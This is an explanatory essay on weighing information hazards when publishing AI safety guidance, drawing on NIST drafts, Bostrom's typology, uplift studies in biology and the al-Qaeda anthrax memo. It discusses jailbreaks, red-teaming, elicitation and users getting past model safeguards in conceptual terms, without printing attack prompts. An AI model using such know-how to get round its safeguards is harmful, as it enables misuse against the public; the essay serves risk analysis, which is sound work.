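# Information hazards in publishing detailed AI safety guidance

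## What AI safety guidance contains and how publishing it could do harm

AI safety guidance is any published document on how to assess or reduce risks from AI. Governments, standards bodies and companies write it for developers, for businesses that build products on developers' models, and for outsiders who want to check the work of both. Most of it is procedural and carries little danger. Some of it deals with how an AI model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and its publisher has to decide how much detail to include. Developers need detail to act on the guidance, and outsiders need it to check whether anyone has followed it, but too much may help someone who wants to cause harm.

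The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, faced this problem in January 2025 with its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The draft is for developers of large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. NIST asks these developers to document, before they train a model, who might misuse it, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, and where in that chain the model would help. They should then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, test the model, put protections in place and publish regular reports. A report should describe the data and methods behind the tests in as much detail as the developer can disclose "without introducing risks to public safety", and the protections in as much detail as the developer can share without making them ineffective.

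Elsewhere in the draft, NIST leans towards openness. It wants developers to record each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and recommends sharing records at that level of detail with other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate. It also recommends sharing descriptions of possible misuse with the public, reasoning that pooling knowledge saves resources. In a footnote, NIST says wide sharing may be wrong for classified details, or for highly sensitive ones that few people know. It leaves developers to weigh the exposure against the benefits of transparency when deciding whom to tell and in how much detail.

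NIST had to make the same choice about its own guidelines. After publishing a first draft in July 2024, it received comments from more than 70 experts. According to its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST made the second draft easier to act on by adding a detailed appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long ones, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. The guidelines are voluntary and may never have been finalized. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the comment period in March 2025 and lists no final version.

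### The vocabulary of testing

Such guidance uses the same few testing terms. A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, how, and with what result. NIST calls this a "threat profile" in AI 800-1. One capability can call for several profiles, since a criminal group and a state would use the automatic discovery of software flaws differently.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets evaluators run the same test cheaply on many models. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to slower, more exact ones if the results are unclear or point to a risk. The score depends on *elicitation*, the techniques evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do, such as rewording prompts, connecting the model to other software, or training it further. An attacker may put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did, so NIST asks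 evaluators to allow for this gap when they interpret the results.

*Safeguards* are protections a developer adds against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or running a second program that detects and blocks them. A *jailbreak* is a technique that a user with ordinary access can use to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Red-teaming* is a structured effort to find flaws, including jailbreaks, by acting as an adversary would. According to NIST, a red team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker could get.

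*Uplift* is how much a source of help raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with what that person could do without it. If a textbook or an older model would have served equally well, the new model's uplift is small, however alarming its answers look. NIST builds a similar comparison into AI 800-1 under the name "marginal risk". In November 2026, with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

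### Who publishes guidance

AI safety guidance comes mainly as standards, government guidelines, industry briefs and reporting templates. A standard is a set of requirements that experts agree on through a formal body. ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known AI standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it. Management standards like this deal with roles, records and reviews, so they have little need to describe what a dangerous model can do.

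Government guidelines are less formal and often more technical. The NIST unit that writes them was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute when it issued AI 800-1, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In January 2026 it presented a narrower draft guideline, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmarks for language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but also hopes to reach people who only use the results, such as procurement specialists.

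In an industry brief, companies describe what they have learned about one practice, usually in a few pages. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes such briefs. Companies can draw on tests that outsiders have not seen, so a brief may contain detail that is hard to find elsewhere. They may also have commercial reasons for withholding some of that detail, and readers cannot easily distinguish these from safety reasons.

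A reporting template is a form for developers to fill in. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs one for companies that follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the European Commission has published another for documenting general-purpose models. The questions themselves reveal almost nothing, but whoever drafts them, for example a question about failed safeguards, influences how much other organisations will disclose.

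A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. It provides evidence about one model, whereas guidance offers advice for many. Developers must also decide how much detail to put in a model report, and that decision may be harder because guidance on red-teaming explains how to look for weaknesses, while in a model report the developer may state which weaknesses testers found in a product that the public can use the same day. A body can keep publishing guidance after it stops publishing evidence. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that NIST's centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and that in August Congress had started asking why. About two weeks later, the centre published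 its draft on uplift.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger that publishers of such documents have in mind. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition concerns risk, so it applies even when no harm occurs. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, explains in *What are information hazards?* that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create a hazard even if the technology later proves safe. A comment from its author under the post adds that the term refers to a risk of some harm and leaves open whether publication is harmful on balance. A document can therefore contain an information hazard and still be well worth publishing. The post also cautions against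 using the term loosely. It recommends "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and notes that applying the term to all of biological research would not help. Applying it to all AI safety guidance would be similarly unhelpful.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information travels, and four of his six categories correspond to material found in guidance. The other two concern what a message reveals about its sender and how vividly it is expressed, which matter less in procedural text. A *data hazard* comes from specific data; his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Guidance should contain nothing that dangerous, and the nearest equivalent is the material behind a test, such as the questions and answers in a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, the exact wording of a jailbreak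 that worked, or the settings that evaluators used for elicitation. A developer who keeps the records that NIST recommends will have prompts and sample data on file, and must decide what to do with them. Elicitation details are hard to handle because a description that lets outsiders verify a low score may also show them how to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can lead to harm even without such data. Bostrom gives the example of using fission to make a bomb, an idea from which a capable team could work out the details. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. Threat models may carry this hazard because they connect a capability with a route to harm. A developer may also create it by stating in a model report that the model completed a dangerous task, even if the report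 leaves out the method.

An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to facts that are already public adds risk. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods for a good one, and a defender's list of the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search. Guidance is full of such lists. By choosing chemical, biological and cyber misuse for the long appendices to AI 800-1, NIST shows which risks it considers priorities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft on terminology, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, to give people who secure such systems a common language. The terms follow the existing research literature, so any added risk would probably come from having the whole field laid out in one place. Whether such lists steer anybody towards harm is an empirical question.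 According to Bostrom, concealment also has dangers, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Bostrom uses the term *template hazard* for information that people pick up by copying, as when a firm imitates a rival's processes or a person takes after a bad role model. Safety guidance consists largely of material meant to be copied. The headings of a threat profile could in principle help someone plan an attack, though an attacker who is able to fill them in probably doesn't need them. A more likely problem is that a developer adopts another company's safety framework without the staff or tests that made it work.

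One passage can carry several of these hazards. Deleting the prompts from a report on jailbreaks removes the data hazard, but readers can still learn the idea and infer that the subject deserves attention. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. A publisher can use his typology to find passages that need a second look, but not to decide which of them to cut.

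### Misuse and misapplication

The harm that guidance can do also depends on its readers' aims. *Misuse* occurs when a reader understands the guidance correctly and uses it to cause harm on purpose. *Misapplication* occurs when a reader without harmful intent misreads the guidance or follows it where it does not fit. Misuse of accurate guidance fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which includes information that enables someone to cause harm. It is less clear whether misapplication fits, because he considers only the harm done by true information.

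The risk that someone plainly misreads guidance is not an information hazard, because any harm would come from a false belief rather than from true information. AI 800-1, for example, applies to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. NIST notes that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, which the draft does not cover. A developer of a small biological model might mistake the figure for a safety threshold and run no tests, but the draft does not support that reading.

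It is less clear whether harm from applying a sound standard in the wrong setting counts as an information hazard. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot's safety for patients exactly as NIST recommends in its draft on benchmarks. The tests are valid and honestly reported, so the hospital buys the system, which then fails with real patients in ways that none of the benchmarks could have detected. NIST does state that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. On one reading, the hospital's error was again a false belief, this time about the scope of the guidance, and Bostrom's definition excludes it. On another, every statement the hospital relied on was true and harm followed from its spread, which is close to what he describes.

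The form of guidance adds to the difficulty because guidance consists mostly of recommendations. Bostrom excludes the harm that an utterance does as a command, such as a dictator's order to invade. A recommendation such as "red-team your safeguards" is neither true nor false. But it rests on the claim that red-teaming reduces a certain risk under certain conditions, which can be true or false. If the author stated the conditions and the reader skipped them, the reader is acting on something the author never claimed, which is close to a misreading. If the author left them out, even a careful reader may be unable to notice the mistake, and whether the guidance was false or true but incomplete depends on how strictly one reads it.

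A commenter on the post by Convergence Analysis raises the related case of people who build a nuclear reactor badly from correct blueprints, and suggests that some designs would tolerate clumsy handling better than others. Recommendations also differ in how much harm they can cause when followed badly. A small firm that keeps poor records does limited damage, but one that tries to simulate an attack realistically without the skill to do so safely could get people hurt. NIST itself warns that realistic imitation of malicious actors may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. Because the information is true and nobody means any harm, this case counts both as misapplication and, on Bostrom's wording, as an information hazard.

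The distinction affects what a publisher should do about a risky passage. Removing detail is the usual remedy for misuse, but the hospital would have needed more detail, such as an explanation of what benchmarks don't test and an example of a purchase for which benchmarks are not enough.

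## When accurate guidance helps someone cause harm

A publisher who cuts a passage from accurate guidance to prevent misuse is relying on an argument with four premises, even if nobody has written them down:

1. The text holds something that a reader who intends harm lacks.
2. Such a reader finds the text and can use it.
3. Using it raises the reader's chance of success, or the damage that follows.
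4. The added harm exceeds the protection that other people gain from the same text.

The argument needs all four. Showing that a passage deals with an alarming subject does not establish any of them.

Much of the vocabulary for testing this argument comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They adapt the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, as well as how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. They were writing about AI research, when the field was arguing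 over whether to release programs that generate convincing text. Their questions also apply to safety guidance, but they need some adjustment because guidance is written for defenders and often restates published work.

### What the reader could have found elsewhere

The usual argument against withholding guidance is that the information is already available. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how people can influence AI search tools through what they post online, justifies its own publication partly on this ground. It acknowledges that manipulators could reuse its methods but notes that firms already sell similar services.

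The objection concerns counterfactual availability, which is how easily a reader could have obtained the same information if this publisher had withheld it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers may discover the information themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's publication. They think researchers should disregard the last possibility when deciding whether to publish. A group that expects a rival to publish the same result next month should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. They apply the same reasoning to the claim that a paper adds little to the existing literature.

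Their rule seems right for guidance containing information that only a handful of organisations hold, such as the settings evaluators used to get the best performance from a particular model. It is harder to accept for facts in textbooks, because publishers cannot withdraw those by agreement. A standards body that ignored existing literature would also have to treat each restatement of common knowledge as a new danger.

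Even so, collecting scattered public facts makes them more useful. Suppose a guideline covers six jailbreaks, each described in a different paper. Its authors test all six on current models, drop the four that no longer work and list the other two in order of reliability. An attacker starting from the literature would have had to find the six papers among hundreds and then waste time on the four jailbreaks that fail. The fair comparison is between the guideline and what that attacker could have put together with reasonable effort, mistakes included.

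There is little direct evidence on how much this work of selecting, ordering and checking helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compared beginners using AI models with beginners using only the internet, and those with AI models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key published paper at the start. The average score on that exercise was 0.534 with AI models and 0.582 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants given the paper mainly had to read and understand it, rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other tasks came from finding the correct source, and a document that points to the correct source might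 help in the same way. This evidence is weak because it comes from one exercise with about 15 participants, the explanation was offered after the result, and the instructions omitted a required section, which complicated the scoring.

AI assistants that search, read and summarise make public facts easier to assemble, so a compilation of public material gives an attacker less of an advantage than it once did. This weakens the case for withholding such a compilation. Private test results and unpublished jailbreaks are still worth protecting because an assistant cannot retrieve them, and they may matter more once related public information is easy to collect.

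Assistants also make mistakes that a beginner may not notice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that laboratory beginners with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A document that experts have checked therefore still offers accuracy that an assistant may not, and once it is public, the assistant can draw on it too.

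A judgement about availability can go out of date quickly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that anyone who restricts a piece of research should record the threat model, the expected harm, and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. The same practice would suit guidance, because a new assistant might do in an afternoon what took a specialist a week when the publisher made the decision.

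### Who could use it

A sceptic may accept that a passage contains something new but still doubt that it would help anyone dangerous, arguing that anyone skilled enough to exploit it could have worked it out alone.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, made up of people who can apply a piece of knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. The size of this group depends on what the publisher releases. Ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw extends the zone to people with very little skill. A scientific insight that only a few leading researchers could have reached extends it upwards to quite capable attackers who would otherwise have missed it. One guidance document can contain both sorts of material. A general threat model mainly helps people who could carry out the steps it describes, whereas anyone can use a list of working jailbreak prompts by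 copying it.

Attackers also differ in resources and access, not only skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), people acting alone in biology gain information and troubleshooting help from AI but still lack practical ability. Organised groups can act on the same information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders may already be able to get past checks that would stop an outsider. States are already highly capable, so their relative gain is probably small, though it may matter more when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Publishers who consider only lone amateurs will probably underestimate the risk, while considering only states may lead them to conclude too quickly that attackers already know everything. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn, in discussing state propaganda, against judging all wrongdoers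 by the most capable ones.

AI assistants reduce the skill a reader needs to act on guidance, which moves the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can do some biological design work themselves, where earlier models gave a person instructions to follow. As a result, more people can use specialist tools, and experts can test many more designs. Keeping a passage brief or abstract therefore gives less protection than it used to, since a reader who cannot follow it may ask an assistant to fill in the steps. The upper edge probably moves too, because assistants also help capable people discover things for themselves. It is unclear whether the zone has become wider or narrower overall.

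Someone who wants to cause harm also has to find the document, and long guidelines on a standards body's website are not an obvious place for criminals to look. A publisher may know of no case in which such a guideline was misused. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about the malicious use of an AI system: whether it is plausible, how well the system performs at it, and whether anyone has been observed doing it. An expert's warning that an attacker could exploit a passage in a guideline is evidence only of plausibility. Observed cases would be stronger evidence, but people who misuse information try to hide it, so a publisher that knows of no cases should be slow to conclude either that misuse is rare or that it is happening undetected.

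### Whether it raises the chance of success

Many biologists would object that a lack of information seldom stops an attacker. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and find hard to write down. If attackers mainly lack this skill, better documents will help them little.

Hong and colleagues tested a version of this claim with AI models in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them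 goals and safety training but no protocols, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, the study's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with parts of the work. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The group with AI models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong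 and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. So few participants finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result does count against the largest effects people had expected. Before seeing the results, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI models and 12% without. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the same post, the researcher cautions that such trials may understate how much the models help outside the laboratory, since participants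 can be slow to learn how to use them and other developers may take months to build useful tools on top of them. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and stronger ones have replaced them.

Zhang and colleagues studied biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer, and found a much larger effect. Of their 57 beginners, ten had no scientific background and answered many written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically completed one coding task each, either with AI models or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with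 AI models divided by the odds without them. On three of the four sets with scores from human experts, the beginners with AI models did better than the experts. The models working alone often did better still, so participants were probably not getting the most out of them.

The studies used different tasks and measures, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, but the contrast still fits the view that AI helps more with digital work than with physical work. Two earlier studies that they cite, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research institute RAND, found that AI gave no significant advantage over the internet in planning biological attacks. But they also report an analysis arguing that experts have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge. They suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners because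 they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is only a weak test of this idea, because it admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. It found no clear sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much the models helped with growing cells.

Both studies measure help from AI models, so they don't directly measure the effect of guidance documents. Unlike a document, a model can answer follow-up questions and adapt to the user's mistakes, though experts may have checked the document more thoroughly. To measure the uplift from a guideline, researchers would have to give two groups the same internet access and the same AI models, and give only one group the guideline. The laboratory results do make it less plausible that a few pages of general biological guidance would enable a beginner to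 complete a complex procedure. They offer much less reassurance about cyberattacks or jailbreaks. Copying a working jailbreak into a chat window takes no practical skill, so the publication's sufficiency, Shevlane and Dafoe's term for how much of the harmful act it supplies, is close to complete.

A measured rise in success at a task also overstates the rise in harm if other obstacles remain. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI models made success five times as likely. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Although this is only a judgement, a publisher who treats a fivefold improvement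 at a task as a fivefold increase in danger is probably mistaken.

### What defenders gain from the same text

Even a passage that gives attackers real help may be worth publishing if it helps defenders more. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* argues that this is true of its measurements, because defenders need them to decide which problems to tackle first, while would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how or observe it in use. It withholds the templates for generating content, which would make manipulation easier. The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' judgement of who benefits, and they have an interest in publishing.

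This defence of openness is most familiar in computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe explain why it often works there. Programmers can usually write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates deliver it to users, or the owner of a website installs it once for everybody. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. Together these conditions favour disclosure, at least once the maker has had time to prepare the patch.

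Publishing accurate details about a threat can do more harm than good when defenders can do little with them. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of abandoning master keys. Owners would have had to replace locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine, so publishing how to make them would do little to help defenders. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

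Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often resembles these less favourable cases because AI can exploit ordinary social habits, as when criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People's trust in familiar voices can't be patched like a software flaw, and few would want to lose it. Programs that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news for research into the threat, found that articles which got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, which they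 say could outweigh a loss of security.

Their conclusion does not apply to all safety guidance. Guidance on jailbreaks may be closer to the software case than the research they had in mind, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or retrain the model for all its users at once. METR makes a similar distinction about releasing models, noting that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it controls but cannot undo some other releases. Once people have downloaded a model, warning its developer will not protect the copies they hold. Even for a hosted model, the fix may be partial, since a filter that blocks one wording may let a variant through. Guidance on biological threats is further from the software case, because defence may depend on laboratories, suppliers and health services, which cannot all act on a warning within weeks.

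A description of a safeguard can help both attackers and defenders, and attackers may gain more from its details. This is presumably why NIST asks developers to describe protections only as far as they can without making them ineffective. How much defenders gain depends on what they would have known anyway. Large technology companies employ people who might well find a weakness without help, so publication may add little to their defences. Small developers and outside reviewers usually have no such staff, so most of the protective value of a guideline that repeats what the largest companies already know probably comes from helping them.

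### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic can show what a publisher has to believe for withholding to make sense. All the numbers below are invented. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the guidance stays private. Publication helps a share *f* of attackers and raises their chance of success by *u* percentage points. It also improves defences, which reduces the chance of success by a proportion *d*. The change in success per attempt is then roughly:

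*f* × *u* − *s* × *d*

The share *f* consists of those who lack the information, find it and can use it. The gain *u* is how much it helps them, and *s* × *d* is the protection everyone else receives.

Suppose that *s* is 1%, *f* is 10%, *u* is 0.5 percentage points and *d* is 5%. Help to attackers adds 10% of 0.5 points, or 0.05 points, to the average chance of success. Better defence removes 5% of 1%, which is also 0.05 points. The two effects cancel, so publishing makes no difference on this measure.

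| Case (*s* = 1%, *u* = 0.5 points) | *f* | *d* | Help to attackers | Better defence | Change in success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | +0.05 points | −0.05 points | 0 |
| Fewer attackers helped | 2% | 5% | +0.01 points | −0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| Weaker benefit to defence | 10% | 1% | +0.05 points | −0.01 points | +0.04 points |

If only 2% of attackers benefit, perhaps because most of them had the information already, publication lowers the chance of success from 1% to 0.96%. If 10% benefit but defenders make little use of the text, so that *d* is only 1%, the chance rises to 1.04%. Two publishers who disagree about only one number can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and neither may have good evidence for their estimate.

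The formula is approximate because better defence also blocks some of the extra successes among attackers whom the text helped. In the starting case, this would remove a further 0.0025 points, which is negligible. Two other omissions are more serious. First, the formula assumes that publication does not change the number of attempted attacks, although drawing attention to a method might do so. If attempts rose by 5% in the starting case, successful attacks would also rise by 5%, even though the chance of success per attempt had not changed. Second, the formula counts every success equally. A passage that helps only a few attackers could still be too dangerous to publish if those few could cause far more damage than the rest.

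Better research would narrow the range of reasonable answers but might not settle the question. Suppose a publisher applied Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for AI models to a baseline of 1%. The gain *u* could then range from −0.26 to 1.62 percentage points. With *f* at 10% and *d* at 5%, publication might lower the chance of success by about 0.08 points or raise it by about 0.11. That estimate is for laboratory help from a model, so using it for a document would add uncertainty.

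The arithmetic is more useful for comparing versions of a document, which Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend. The publisher in the starting case could remove the exact prompts from a chapter on jailbreaks but keep the explanation of why they work and how to test for them. If the share of attackers who benefit falls from 10% to 2%, while the benefit to defence falls only from 5% to 4%, the edited chapter lowers the chance of success by 0.03 points. On these invented numbers, publishing the edited chapter is better than publishing the full text or nothing. If developers could not test their safeguards without the prompts, *d* would fall much further, and most of that advantage could disappear.

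## When a warning draws attention to a dangerous possibility

A chapter on jailbreaks still poses an attention hazard without the prompts, because readers can see that experts took the subject seriously. A credible ranking of threats poses a greater one because it shows an attacker where to look first, even if every item on it is public.

A hypothetical example shows how much a warning could help an attacker. Suppose an attacker has 40 options, only two of which would work, and has time to investigate three. Choosing at random gives about a 15% chance of investigating at least one that works. If experts publish a list of the eight most worrying options and both are on it, choosing from the list raises the chance to about 64%, even though the list contains no instructions or secrets. The gain is smaller if the attacker already knew roughly what experts feared. The list could even lead the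 attacker to fail, because experts who rank threats by potential damage may list eight options that this attacker could never carry out.

Bostrom notes that if public discussion concentrates on viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals, even without a formal list of threats.

### Which parts of guidance narrow the search

Priority lists are the most obvious example of warnings that draw attention to dangerous possibilities, but the effect depends on how specific they are. Anyone who follows the news could have named the subjects of NIST's long appendices on misuse. A list of the attack steps that a model helps with most would narrow an attacker's search much further.

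Severity ratings rank the dangers in a warning, but they mainly show attackers what experts fear. If a developer publishes both the severity and likelihood estimates that NIST requests, the likelihood estimate is probably more useful to an attacker because it includes an expert judgement about what would work.

A statement that a particular model has weak safeguards affects which tool an attacker chooses, not which attack. Zhang and colleagues list the models that beginners used in their biology study and report that 89.6% of the participants with AI models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but a reader could still take these findings as advice on which products to try. Such advice goes out of date when the developer strengthens the safeguards or replaces the model, whereas a list of dangerous subjects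 may stay useful for decades.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known example of this hazard is a memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. It came to light because a looter in Kabul sold a desktop computer to the Wall Street Journal. Cullison and Higgins described the machine in *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* on 31 December 2001. It held hundreds of documents and video files, the earliest from 1997. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid $1,100 for it and said US officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

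The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints a long extract from the memo, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri was writing to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book on chemical and biological weapons. He first noted the book's emphasis on how early the enemy had started thinking about such weapons. He added that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He also used the book to find further reading and attached a list of references for Atif to obtain.

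The extract does not identify the warnings or show when al-Zawahiri noticed them. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that he may have meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. In WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), Peter Klein, a producer of the television programme *60 Minutes*, said that the "enemy" was himself and every other reporter who covered bioterrorism. But the smallpox report he then discussed first aired in October 2000, a year and a half after the memo, so it cannot have been one of the warnings.

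Other evidence complicates the claim that warnings started al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. If he is right, an attack drew al-Qaeda's attention, and defenders could not have prevented that by keeping quiet. The Long War Journal (2005) dates the formal programme to April 1999 but notes that Abu Khabab, who worked on these weapons for al-Qaeda, had been working independently before then. In March 1999 Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported from Cairo that defendants in an Egyptian trial claimed bin Laden's followers had bought biological weapons by post. Nobody appears to have verified that claim. None of this proves al-Zawahiri wrong, because he gave no date, but it makes his one sentence a poor basis for a history of the programme.

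The programme achieved little. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward, and al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist. He could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The microbiologist's replacement, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion in late 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

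Accounts differ on how far he got. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first thought. According to the Deccan Herald, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, believes that al-Qaeda had a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001, though apparently not a usable weapon.

Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, used the memo to support a much stronger claim in the Los Angeles Times (2006), that exaggeration of the threat was "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in such weapons. One sentence from one group cannot support a claim about terrorist groups in general. We know of the memo only because a looter happened to sell a computer, and groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have left no comparable record. Al-Zawahiri was also arguing for a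 new project, so he had a reason to cite the enemy's fear in its favor.

The memo supports the narrower conclusion that a senior member of a terrorist group said public warnings had influenced what the group looked into. It is also consistent with the view that interest in a weapon achieves little without the skill to make it. But the case is not a clear example of an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. The warnings al-Zawahiri remembered were about how easy the weapons were to make, and al-Qaeda did not find them easy to make. If those warnings were exaggerated, a publisher could have avoided part of the harm by describing the difficulties accurately.

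### What research on suicide reporting has measured

Much better evidence on attention comes from research on how news coverage of suicide affects later deaths. Readers already know that suicide exists, so any effect must come mostly from what the report brings to mind and how it presents suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies that compared deaths before and after reports of real suicides, with a follow-up of two months or less.

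The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) describes an analysis of 31 studies in which suicide rates rose by an average of 13% over the 28 days after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* adds that, in the same analysis, when the reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

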